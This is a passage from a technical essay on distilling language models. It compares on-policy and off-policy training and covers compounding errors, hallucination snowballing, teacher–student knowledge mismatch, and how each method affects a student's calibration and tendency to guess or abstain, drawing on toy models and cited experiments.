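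The quadratic bound has also come under theoretical attack. It holds the error rate per token fixed and asks how bad the text can get. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how good a student becomes after training on n expert texts with the log loss, −Σ log student(token | prefix), which is the usual loss for off-policy distillation on sampled text. Adding up the log losses of the tokens gives the log loss of the whole text, so this training fits the probabilities of complete texts. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

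shortfall in score ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| ÷ δ) ÷ n

Here R is the highest total score a text can receive, and |Π| is the number of different students that training could produce. The formula doesn't include the text's length. If a correct answer receives one point as a whole, R is 1 and long answers are no harder to imitate than short ones. If every token can receive a point, R equals the length and the shortfall grows linearly with it.

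The proof compares the tokens that the student and the expert would each choose next at every position in a text. The chance that they ever disagree is the same whether the text follows the student's choices or the expert's, because the two texts are identical up to the first disagreement. A student that rarely disagrees with the expert anywhere in the expert's texts will therefore rarely disagree when it writes alone. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no on-policy method can improve on this guarantee for every kind of student.

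Foster and colleagues' result requires that some setting of the student's weights reproduce the expert exactly, and that the student share its weights across positions, as language models do. The guarantee is weaker for an expert that chooses at random, as a teacher does when it samples text. For such an expert, the number of texts needed can grow with the square of their length if every token counts toward the score, although on-policy methods face the same limit. In experiments with a walking simulation and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make imitation noticeably harder. Error did grow with length in a language task that involved closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the longer tasks needing a more complex expert.

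A distilled student is usually too small to meet the requirement that it can reproduce the teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, with distillation as an example. They measure error by squared Hellinger distance, which compares the two models' probabilities for complete texts. Even when some possible student is within ε² of the teacher, training with the log loss can produce a student whose distance is proportional to ε² times the length of the text, until it nears the maximum. On-policy training doesn't avoid this problem, because the same linear growth can occur with any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, including those that on-policy imitation algorithms use. Theory therefore allows a small student's errors to grow with length under either method, and how much they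 grow can only be found by measurement.

### Measurements in distilled models

Wang and colleagues measured exposure bias while distilling a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into a 3-billion-parameter one, using the teacher's text throughout. They compared soft labels, which are the teacher's full probabilities, with a mixture of soft labels and hard labels, which are single tokens sampled from the teacher. With the mixture, the student matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's prefixes, but exposure bias fell enough to more than compensate. Average accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks was 51.9% with soft labels, 52.5% with hard labels, 53.6% with a fixed mixture and 55.2% with the best variant.

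They explain that this happens because some tokens matter more than others. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign ruins a calculation, while changing "excellent" to "great" hardly affects a conversation. They call positions where the token must be exact "bridges" and positions where it can vary "gardens". Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on one token, which prevents errors at bridges, while soft labels preserve variety in gardens.

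The fixed mixture also beat OPD by 1.43% on average at about a tenth of the training cost, so a developer can reduce exposure bias without any text from the student. The two approaches can be combined, and mixed labels on the student's own text did better than soft labels alone.

*DistillLens* (2026) describes a related measure called excess accumulated error, which Gu and colleagues adapted for MiniLLM. It is the percentage by which the student's total divergence from the teacher on the student's own text exceeds what the total would have been at the per-token rate seen on the teacher's text. A student with an average divergence of 0.25 per token on its own text and 0.20 on the teacher's has an excess of 25%. A student with 0.60 on both has no excess, although it is a much worse copy of the teacher, so a low score is little evidence that the student is good.

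Compounding errors should be most visible in long answers, but there is less evidence about those. Piskorz and colleagues limited their comparison to reasoning of at most 2,000 tokens and left longer rollouts for future work.

Long rollouts also cause problems for the teacher. *ADWIN* (2026) measures, at each position in 2,048 student rollouts, how unlikely the text is under the teacher and how often the student's tokens are among the teacher's most likely. It argues that deviations lead to further deviations and make the teacher's later feedback less useful. It therefore looks for an early stretch of each rollout where the feedback is still reliable. OPD gets the student used to its own prefixes, but it relies on the teacher to evaluate text that is unfamiliar to the teacher.

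### Unfamiliar prefixes and missing facts

When a student answers factual questions, one false statement can lead to others. Suppose it gives the wrong town as the botanist's birthplace. In its training text, a place name is usually followed by details that fit the place, so the student may go on to describe the town's botanical garden and the father's job there. Researchers call this hallucination snowballing. It resembles compounding error, but the student may be copying the teacher perfectly, because the teacher might continue the false story in the same way. This is why the teacher in the ice-cube example from Thinking Machines did not penalize the wrong final answer.

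On-policy distillation (OPD) can stop one false statement from leading to more only if the teacher would correct or question that statement when continuing the student's text. If the teacher gives a reasonable probability to "or rather" or "I'm not certain of that", the student can learn to correct itself. It would rarely learn this from the teacher's own text, where the mistake seldom occurs. But if the teacher would continue the false story, OPD trains the student to do the same.

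Snowballing starts after the wrong town. The wrong town itself may have nothing to do with an unfamiliar prefix, because the words "The botanist was born in" are the same whoever wrote them. A tester can check this by cutting off the teacher's text just before the crucial token, letting the student continue, and comparing its accuracy with its accuracy after its own text. The results might look like this:

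| | Accuracy after the teacher's prefix | Accuracy after the student's prefix | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step of a long calculation | 90% | 60% | Unfamiliar prefix |
| Botanist's birthplace | 10% | 10% | Missing fact |

The student can usually do the last step of the calculation, but its earlier mistakes lower its accuracy. Training on its own text could regain some of the lost 30 points by teaching it to avoid those mistakes or recover from them. On the birthplace, the student is wrong 90% of the time whether it or the teacher wrote the prefix, so changing the author can't help. The tester has to make sure that the teacher's prefix contains no clues. If the prefix named the town, the student could copy it, and a missing fact would look like exposure bias.

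DAgger's guarantee has the same limit. The guarantee is relative to the best available learner, so if no learner of that size could store the fact, the resulting error remains in the bound.

OPD might still teach the fact, since the teacher's probabilities contain it, but the cause would be the teacher's feedback rather than the change of prefix. Feedback on sampled tokens works slowly when the student hardly ever writes the right answer. Thinking Machines met this problem when building an assistant to answer questions about internal company documents the model had never seen. Its post notes that the probability of producing the relevant tokens often starts at zero, and recommends training on the new material first, because ordinary fine-tuning can add tokens to what the student might write, while reverse KL selects among those it can already produce.

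### When the student's text is too poor to score

OPD can even make a student worse if it doesn't yet write passable text. In *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, using about 1,000 prompts per task. In translation from Assamese, a language with little training data, the student started with a score of 44.5 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. OPD lowered the score to 36.1, while training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on human translations instead raised it to 73.3. One rollout from an even smaller student repeated "in the past" dozens of times, and a teacher's next-word probabilities for such a text have little to do with translation.

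Their remedy, speculative knowledge distillation (SKD), has the two models write the training text together:

1. The student proposes a token.
2. If the token is among the teacher's 25 likeliest at that position, it stays. Otherwise, the teacher samples a replacement.
3. The student continues from the result. When the text is complete, training reduces the divergence between the two models at every token.

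DAgger can similarly let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor learner doesn't waste time in irrelevant situations. SKD makes this choice for each token instead of following a schedule. In the translation task, the teacher replaced 40.9% of tokens at the start, 9.7% after 150 training steps and about 5% by the end, so the text became more on-policy as the student improved.

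The table shows results for the Gemma student, which started either from the standard chat model or from a version first fine-tuned on the human answers. The arithmetic score is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Starting point and task | Human text with teacher's probabilities | OPD | SKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, translation | 73.3 | 36.1 | 75.3 |
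| Chat model, arithmetic | 22.5 | 25.3 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuned first, translation | 73.5 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Fine-tuned first, arithmetic | 22.0 | 28.8 | 29.2 |

Fine-tuning the student first removed nearly all of SKD's advantage over OPD, so for this student the mixing mattered mainly when the starting point was poor. However, students that only switched from human text to their own text halfway through training did worse than with SKD, and often worse than with one kind of text throughout.

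SKD's filter is a weak check on facts because it accepts any token among the teacher's 25 most likely. A wrong town in that group would pass even if the teacher assigned it a probability of only 0.1%. Errors in reasoning can pass too. One problem described an igloo with five rows of 12 snow bricks and five rows of 8, which makes 100 bricks. In the SKD rollout, both numbers were multiplied by ten rows instead of five, giving 200. When the filter rejects a wrong town, the teacher will probably supply the right one, and the student then practices continuing from a fact it could not have produced itself.

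## Why would copying a better-informed teacher make a student guess?

When a teacher supplies a fact that the student lacks, the student may also learn that questions of this kind get confident answers. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, used this idea to explain hallucination in an April 2023 lecture, available from Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

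According to The Decoder, Schulman compared the facts in a model's weights to a knowledge graph, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from the graph and puts the result into words. Suppose the fine-tuning data pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi". The model already has that fact, so it learns to retrieve facts and state them. If another question is about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and pre-training never covered *Solo*, the model is still trained to produce the title, so it learns to answer even when it lacks the fact. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, such as Alpaca, would hallucinate more for this reason.

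Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, makes the argument only for questions that a model must answer from its own weights. If the model doesn't know the answer in a training example, it may memorize that one question and answer, which does little harm and little good. Or it may generalize and learn to make things up. People who write training data can't avoid such examples, because they don't know what the model knows.

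Conversely, if the student knows where the botanist was born but the teacher doesn't, the teacher's refusal trains the student to withhold the answer. Goldberg expected models trained on GPT's output to learn both to guess and to withhold answers they know, because they know different facts than GPT does.

One reader of the post objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights might simply add the missing fact, as pre-training does, and that nobody thinks pre-training teaches a model to lie. Another objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, supervised fine-tuning produced fewer hallucinations than either the base model or reinforcement learning, although a third replied that this figure was misleading because it averaged over model sizes.

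Leo Gao had made a related argument in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a model to give high probability to what an expert did, and off-policy distillation on sampled text is one example. Let z be something the expert knew and the model doesn't, such as the botanist's birthplace. The model's best imitation of the expert is then

P(text | prompt) = Σ_z P(z | prompt) × P(text | prompt, z)

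Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing z and then writing what the expert would have written if the guess were true. An expert who knew the town would state it plainly, so the model picks a town at random, according to its probabilities, and states it just as plainly. Gao's argument also implies that a model that is worse than its expert at mental arithmetic will still use a calculator only as often as the expert did. A search agent that copies a better-informed teacher could likewise look things up too rarely.

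### What the training loss rewards

The training loss doesn't itself reward overconfidence. Suppose that, given what the student knows about a group of obscure botanists, each has a 40% chance of having been born in one town, a 10% chance for another, and a 1% chance for each of fifty more. If the student gives the towns these probabilities, its average log loss is 2.9. If it gives the most likely town 95% and divides the rest equally, its average loss rises to 4.2, because the loss is large in the 60% of cases where that town is wrong. An ideal student therefore stays calibrated token by token. Matching the teacher's full probabilities with forward KL has a similar effect, because the best student averages the teacher's probabilities over the questions it can't tell apart, but reverse KL doesn't guarantee this.

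The person asking sees the student's sentence but not its probabilities. If the teacher always answers, the student assigns nearly 100% probability to "She was born in" and then divides its probability among the towns. A town sampled at temperature 1 is right 17.5% of the time (0.4² + 0.1² + 50 × 0.01²), and the sentence reads the same whether it is right or wrong. If the teacher declines 5% of such questions and the student can't tell which, the student also declines 5%. Out of 100 questions, it answers about 17 correctly and 78 incorrectly, and declines 5. Its token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but its decisions about when to answer reflect the teacher's knowledge rather than its own.

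Real models don't stay calibrated even in this limited sense. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. A model that knew nothing about individuals could do no better than give each birthplace its frequency in the whole population, and the log loss of that strategy served as a baseline. The model soon reached the baseline and stayed there for a long time before it began to learn which facts belonged to whom. At the same time as it began to learn this, it started making confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in the training data. It was less confident about these people than about those it had seen, so it still had some signal of what it didn't know.

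This experiment had no teacher, and its training text was true by construction. A mismatch in knowledge between teacher and student is therefore not the only cause of guessing, and removing it wouldn't make a student calibrated. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) argues that distillation also introduces systematic errors, so a student's uncertainty can diverge from its teacher's.

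### Labels from a larger model

Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested Schulman's prediction in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, using two LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained on 80% of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset and tested on the rest.

1. Each model answered the training questions.
2. If a model's answer contained one that TriviaQA accepts, the accepted answer became the label for that question. Otherwise the label was "I don't know".
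3. One copy of the 7B model trained on the labels from its own answers, and another copy trained on the labels from the 13B model's answers.

Both sets of labels used TriviaQA's wording for the answers, so they differed only in which questions were labeled "I don't know". Wee and Baghdadi tested both students on 17,524 new questions after one to five passes through the training data (epochs). The table gives their counts and the share of attempted answers that were wrong.

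| Epochs | Own labels: right | Own labels: wrong | Own labels: share wrong | 13B labels: right | 13B labels: wrong | 13B labels: share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,205 | 675 | 8.6% | 8,390 | 1,168 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 7,019 | 1,072 | 13.2% | 7,904 | 1,546 | 16.4% |
| 3 | 7,362 | 704 | 8.7% | 7,495 | 1,459 | 16.3% |
| 4 | 7,016 | 643 | 8.4% | 7,887 | 2,150 | 21.4% |
| 5 | 6,614 | 426 | 6.1% | 7,475 | 1,134 | 13.2% |

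The larger model's labels raised the number of wrong answers by 125% on average. Part of the rise came from the student answering more often, since "I don't know" replies fell by 16%. But the student's answers also became less reliable, and after five epochs the share that were wrong was more than twice as high.

Right answers rose too, by 11% on average, so the student with its own labels had been declining some questions it could have answered. Which student is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the student with the 13B labels scores higher after one, two and five epochs. If a wrong answer loses three points, the student with its own labels scores higher every time.

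The results are noisy. Trained on its own labels, the student gave 675 wrong answers after one epoch, 1,072 after two and 704 after three, and Wee and Baghdadi report only one count for each epoch. The 13B model also knew more answers, so its labels contained fewer refusals. The experiment can't separate the effect of fewer refusals from the effect of attaching them to the wrong questions.

The 13B labels were also more cautious than a real teacher's text, because questions the 13B model got wrong were labeled "I don't know". Off-policy distillation would have trained the student on the 13B model's confident mistakes. Neither student trained on its own text, so the experiment doesn't show whether on-policy distillation would have helped.

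### Copying the response to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, separated the number of refusals from their placement. They took 12 answers per TriviaQA question from Llama 2 7B and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar each question was. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data:

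| Labels in training | Response as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, true answers elsewhere | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed without regard to familiarity | Refusals did not vary with familiarity |

The second and third versions contained the same number of refusals, so the model learned when to decline from which questions were refused. This supports Wee and Baghdadi's interpretation, since the questions a larger model refuses are partly the wrong ones for a smaller model to refuse.

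Kang and colleagues explain this with what they call an intelligent "blind guess". A model struggles to learn the separate answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can still lower its loss by learning what the labels on such questions look like overall:

P_unf = the single distribution P that minimizes Σ loss(P, label) over the unfamiliar training examples

The model then falls back on P_unf when asked an unfamiliar question. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the labels on unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. A general habit of answering wouldn't produce this pattern, so the result supports a more specific version of Schulman's argument, in which the student copies whatever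 responses its training data gave for questions it couldn't answer.

In another experiment, models were trained with reinforcement learning on their own answers. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Declining to answer lost 3 points in one version and scored 0 in the other. A random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the model penalized for declining increasingly guessed at random, while the other increasingly declined. When declining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

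Training a model on its own text therefore didn't stop it from guessing when guessing scored better than declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that on most benchmarks, a model that always guesses when unsure likewise outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Goldberg adds that a reward can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never writes it, so the model may first need some supervised examples of refusals.

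### Guessing and forgetting

The best-known experiments on fine-tuning with unknown facts mostly measured damage to what a model already knew. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, meaning facts the model had never produced in their tests. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already knew. When they stopped training at the best score on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those facts from the data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned all of them, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen.

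A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the data is unknown, learning all the known examples and none of the unknown ones gives an accuracy of 40.6%. Learning the unknown ones as well lowers it to 36.4%. The harm was largest when all the data was unknown. Accuracy on questions the original model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where places are located could make answers about who founded a company less accurate.

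This result partly answers the reader who objected to Goldberg that fine-tuning might simply add missing facts. In this experiment, fine-tuning did add new facts, but slowly, and the model forgot some older ones.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to generate answers that had no basis in what it knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tested that explanation by teaching models the countries of invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If answering unknown questions were itself the cause, both kinds of name should do equal harm. With a million new facts, accuracy on known places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the realistic names caused a drop of 10.3 points. Replacing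 one piece of each name with random characters reduced the drop to 7.2 points, replacing two reduced it to 3.8, and pure identifiers caused a drop of 2.1. The main cause appears to be interference, in which changing the weights to store a new fact disturbs facts about similar names.

This weakens Gekhman and colleagues' results as evidence for Schulman's argument, but it doesn't refute the argument. Schulman's argument was about questions the model can't answer, whereas the experiment with invented places measured accuracy on questions the model could answer before training. A student might learn a million identifiers and still remember where Milan is, but also have learned to name a country for every identifier it has never seen.

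The distribution of new facts also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on four kinds of fact about invented people, including birth year and university. When every training example of one kind was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. A small number of new facts did more harm when the data contained no known facts of the same kind. The model's attention to the person's name in the question also weakened, and adding a little known material late in training largely repaired this. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy when they fine-tuned on new people, but attention in their model stayed stable, so they attributed the damage to the layers that store facts. A teacher that introduces an entirely unfamiliar subject may therefore do more harm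 than one that spreads the same number of new facts across familiar subjects.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". With half the data unknown, the model trained on these labels was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both at the early stopping point and after 50 epochs. Over the same period, the accuracy of the model that always answered fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. At the early stopping point, the model with the new labels answered only 58.7% of questions, so it got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model that always answered. Wee and Baghdadi's student with its own labels also gave fewer right answers but far fewer wrong ones.

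### Confident style without the facts

In practice, many students copy long, varied answers from a stronger chatbot. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitations' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the base LLaMA model's outputs had an authoritative tone. After training on 20 million tokens of ChatGPT's text, 99% did, compared with 98% of ChatGPT's own outputs.

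The students' factual accuracy didn't improve in the same way. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31. ChatGPT also generated the targeted data, about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted factual questions | 22 | 27 |

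The students trained on broad conversations therefore sounded as sure as ChatGPT but knew less than before, or at least showed less of what they knew. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that some of the drop came from a mismatch between the conversational style and the test's format. Training on targeted data raised scores, so text from a better-informed model doesn't always make a student less accurate. Six thousand examples can't cover most of the facts in the test, so the student probably learned mainly to retrieve its own knowledge in the right format. Schulman's account predicts this for facts the student already knows. But the scores count only right answers, so they don't show whether either kind of student guessed more often when it should have declined to answer.

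*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) connects the two effects. It examined prompts that students answered correctly by majority vote before distillation but got wrong afterward. On factual questions, these students often still produced the right answer in at least one of 16 attempts, but not as the majority answer. The paper attributes this to overconfidence that the teacher acquired from its own rewards and passed on to the student.

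### Who wrote the text and whose knowledge set the labels

Most of the mismatch argument depends on whose knowledge determines the right response to an unfamiliar question, and less of it on who wrote the text. Kang and colleagues' experiments cover all four combinations:

| Who wrote the answers in training | Answering is the better response to unfamiliar questions | Declining is the better response to unfamiliar questions |
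|---|---|---|
| Someone else | The model guesses | The model declines |
| The model itself | The model guesses | The model declines |

The result depends on the column, not the row. Wee and Baghdadi's experiment also fits this pattern, because the answers came from TriviaQA in both cases and only the placement of the refusals changed. A developer could therefore reduce this kind of guessing by basing the labels on the student's own success rate, without any text from the student.

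It still matters who writes the text, because only the student's own text regularly contains the mistakes it tends to make, and a scorer can penalize them there. Goldberg's definition of reinforcement learning covers any method in which a model writes its own answers and an external scorer judges them, which includes on-policy distillation. But Goldberg's argument also assumes that the scorer penalizes invented answers and gives some credit for declining. A better-informed teacher may only penalize the invented answers, because it knows where the botanist was born and is unlikely to give "I don't know" a high probability.

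## Can a teacher's token-by-token scores tell a student what it does not know?

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would be to write it after the same text. The score doesn't depend on what the student knows. If a student replies "I don't know" to the question about the botanist, the teacher gives those words the same probability whether the student has no idea or could have named the town.

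The scores can still affect the student's refusals indirectly. A student that lacks a fact will write many wrong answers, and if the teacher penalizes them heavily enough, declining may become the student's highest-scoring option. The size of this effect depends on how often the teacher declines and on whether the penalty for a wrong town also counts against the earlier words that committed the student to naming one.

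### Four combinations of knowledge

The teacher, the student, both or neither may know the answer to a question. To compare these cases, treat each complete response as a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, with these invented probabilities:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher or student that knows | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Student that doesn't know | 8% | 72% | 20% |
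| Teacher that doesn't know and guesses | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| Teacher that doesn't know and declines | 1% | 9% | 90% |

Scoring each response by log [teacher ÷ student], so that positive numbers encourage it, gives:

| Who knows | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher | +2.5 | −3.2 | −2.3 |
| Only the student (teacher guesses) | −2.3 | +3.4 | 0 |
| Only the student (teacher declines) | −4.6 | +1.1 | +3.8 |
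| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither (teacher guesses) | +0.2 | +0.2 | −2.3 |
| Neither (teacher declines) | −2.1 | −2.1 | +1.5 |

**Only the teacher knows.** In the botanist question, the teacher's scores favor the right town, but the student names it in only 8% of its rollouts. The scores also penalize "I don't know", even though that is the reply the user needs from this student. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) connects overconfidence in on-policy distillation to this gap between what the teacher and student know, which developers widen on purpose when they show the teacher the answer.

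The penalties may also never go away. In synthetic experiments, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) trained four models with a teacher that had learned new facts. None of the students got more than about 30% of its rollouts exactly right, and reverse KL leveled off above zero. Most of the remaining divergence was at positions that depended on a held-out fact, where the teacher put most of its probability on the correct digits and the student spread its probability over candidates it couldn't distinguish.

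When only the student knows the answer, a teacher that guesses rewards wrong answers and penalizes the right one, while a teacher that declines to answer pushes the student to withhold what it knows. Large teachers usually know more than small students, but a student with newer or more specialized training data will know some things its teacher doesn't.

When both models know the answer, the scores are zero because the two models have identical probabilities. If the student were right only 80% of the time, the teacher's scores would favor the right answer and the student would become more reliable. The teacher's behavior suits a student that also knows the answer.

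**When neither the teacher nor the student knows the answer**, the result depends on whether the teacher guesses or abstains. A teacher that guesses penalizes abstention exactly as much as one that knows the answer, since both abstain 2% of the time. A teacher that abstains correctly teaches the student to abstain, but it would teach the same thing to a student that knew the answer.

This last case may be common. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) followed a student through ordinary pre-training and tested it on three sets of factual questions. It sorted the questions by the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for the first token of the answer. By the end of pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth of questions where the teacher was most certain, and 5% in the fifth where it was least certain.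 A teacher's uncertainty therefore gives some indication of which facts a student lacks.

But this is uncertainty about which answer to name, because the test supplied all the text up to the answer's first token. A student that copied this uncertainty would vary its guesses without declining to answer more often. Reverse KL can remove even that variety. Jin, Min and colleagues report in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that it reduces diversity and gives unstable learning signals where the teacher's entropy is high. Adding forward KL at those positions raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points. All their benchmarks were in mathematics, so the effect on factual guessing is unknown.

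Before training, a developer can sort questions by how often the teacher and student answer them correctly. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) draws eight responses per problem from each model. A problem has a "knowledge gap" if the teacher sometimes succeeds and the student never does, and a "precision gap" if the student succeeds at least once but less often than the teacher. The method gives no priority to problems where the student does as well or better, which reduces the damage when only the student knows the answer. However, a student that occasionally solves a problem will often fail all eight attempts. Sorting also doesn't change the teacher's scores, so "I don't know" still scores poorly on problems with a knowledge gap.

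### A toy model of abstention

A response can become more likely even when its score is negative, because the reverse-KL gradient raises the probability of any response that scores above the student's average. When only the teacher knows the answer, the scores in the table average −2.6, weighted by how often the student gives each response. Abstention scores −2.3, so its probability rises slightly.

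A toy model shows where this process ends. The teacher answers every question correctly 95% of the time and wrongly 3% of the time, and abstains the other 2%. When the student attempts an answer, it is right with probability q. Training can't change q and can only change a, the student's probability of abstaining. The student can sense how reliable it is, so it can learn a different a for each value of q. Its three responses then have these probabilities:

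right = (1 − a) × q

wrong = (1 − a) × (1 − q)

abstain = a

Under forward KL, the part of the loss that depends on a is

−0.98 × log(1 − a) − 0.02 × log a

This is lowest at a = 0.02, whatever q is. Forward KL weights responses by the teacher's probabilities, so the student's tendency to be wrong has no effect on how often it should abstain.

Reverse KL over whole answers is

(1 − a) × [log((1 − a) ÷ 0.98) + K] + a × log(a ÷ 0.02)

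where K is the KL divergence between the student's attempted answers and the teacher's:

K = q × log(q ÷ 0.969) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ 0.031)

The numbers 0.969 and 0.031 are the shares of the teacher's attempted answers that are right and wrong. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a ÷ (1 − a) = (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × exp(K)

The student's odds of abstaining are the teacher's odds times a factor that grows as the student's answers diverge from the teacher's. At q = 0.1, K is 2.82 and the factor is 16.7, so the student abstains about 25% of the time.

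| Student's chance of being right, q | Forward KL | Reverse KL, whole answers | Reverse KL, immediate token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 2.1% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 5.6% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| 0 | 2% | 40% | 2% |

The last column describes training with a discount factor of zero. Suppose the student now abstains 20% of the time and otherwise begins "She was born in". The teacher would begin that way 98% of the time, so this opening scores log(0.98 ÷ 0.80) = +0.2, while opening with "I don't know" scores −2.3. A wrong town then scores −3.4, but that penalty affects only the choice of town, not the opening. Training therefore pushes the student to answer more often until it abstains as rarely as the teacher, 2% of the time.

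In this model, the methods of Thinking Machines and of Agarwal and colleagues would both teach the student to abstain as often as the teacher does. Gu and colleagues' full-credit method is closer to the third column.

Even the abstention rates in the third column are too low. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores zero, a student with q = 0.1 should always abstain. Abstaining 25% of the time raises its average score from −0.78 to −0.60. A student that is always wrong still answers 60% of the time. The teacher answers wrongly 3% of the time and abstains 2% of the time, and the student, which can only answer wrongly or abstain, does so in the same three-to-two ratio.

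The formula also multiplies the teacher's odds of abstaining, so it has little effect when those odds are tiny. If the teacher abstains once in a million answers and is wrong 3% of the time, a student with q = 0.1 will abstain about once in 59,000. In practice, the student might never write "I don't know" during training, so there would be nothing to reinforce.

These results depend on the student being able to detect its own reliability. If it can't, it must abstain equally often on every question. With half the questions at q = 0.9 and half at q = 0.1, reverse KL over whole answers would give 7.9% abstention on both halves. The student would refuse too many questions it could answer and too few that it couldn't. Kadavath and colleagues found that models carry a signal of their own reliability, but the student would have to learn to base its refusals on it.

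The model also treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose every wrong answer from the student with q = 0.1 names the same town, and the teacher gives that town a probability of 0.1%. The penalty for a wrong answer would then be harsher, which would raise abstention from 25% to 88%. Reverse KL therefore discourages strange mistakes much more than plausible ones, although plausible mistakes are harder for a user to notice.

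Real training can also change q, since the teacher gives the right town a higher probability. And a real student has more than three possible responses. It might write "possibly Graz, but I'm not sure", which a teacher that knows the town would also be unlikely to write.

### When teachers prefer wrong answers

In the toy model, the teacher always gives a wrong answer a worse score than a right one. *Distillation Traps and Guards* tested whether real teachers do this. It drew 16 rollouts per prompt from each student and compared the teacher's total scores for rollouts that reached the right answer with its total scores for rollouts that reached a wrong one. The table shows how often the wrong rollouts scored better. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, this would happen about 50% of the time.

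| Teacher and student | Harder mathematics | CommonsenseQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B to 4B | 27.0% | 39.2% | 27.8% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B to 4B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 8B to 1.7B | 39.0% | 36.7% | 47.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 14B to 1.7B | 38.6% | 33.6% | 47.1% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 32B to 1.7B | 37.9% | 31.9% | 50.4% | 65.6% |

On SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions, all three Qwen teachers favored the wrong-answer text more than half the time, and the largest did so most often. Neither model can answer many of these questions, probably, since the 8-billion-parameter teacher gets only 32% of them right. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher gets even fewer right (24%) yet favored the wrong-answer text on only 38% of prompts. Answer length may also matter. The total score adds up every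 token, so a short wrong answer may score higher than a long right one because it has fewer tokens to lower its total.

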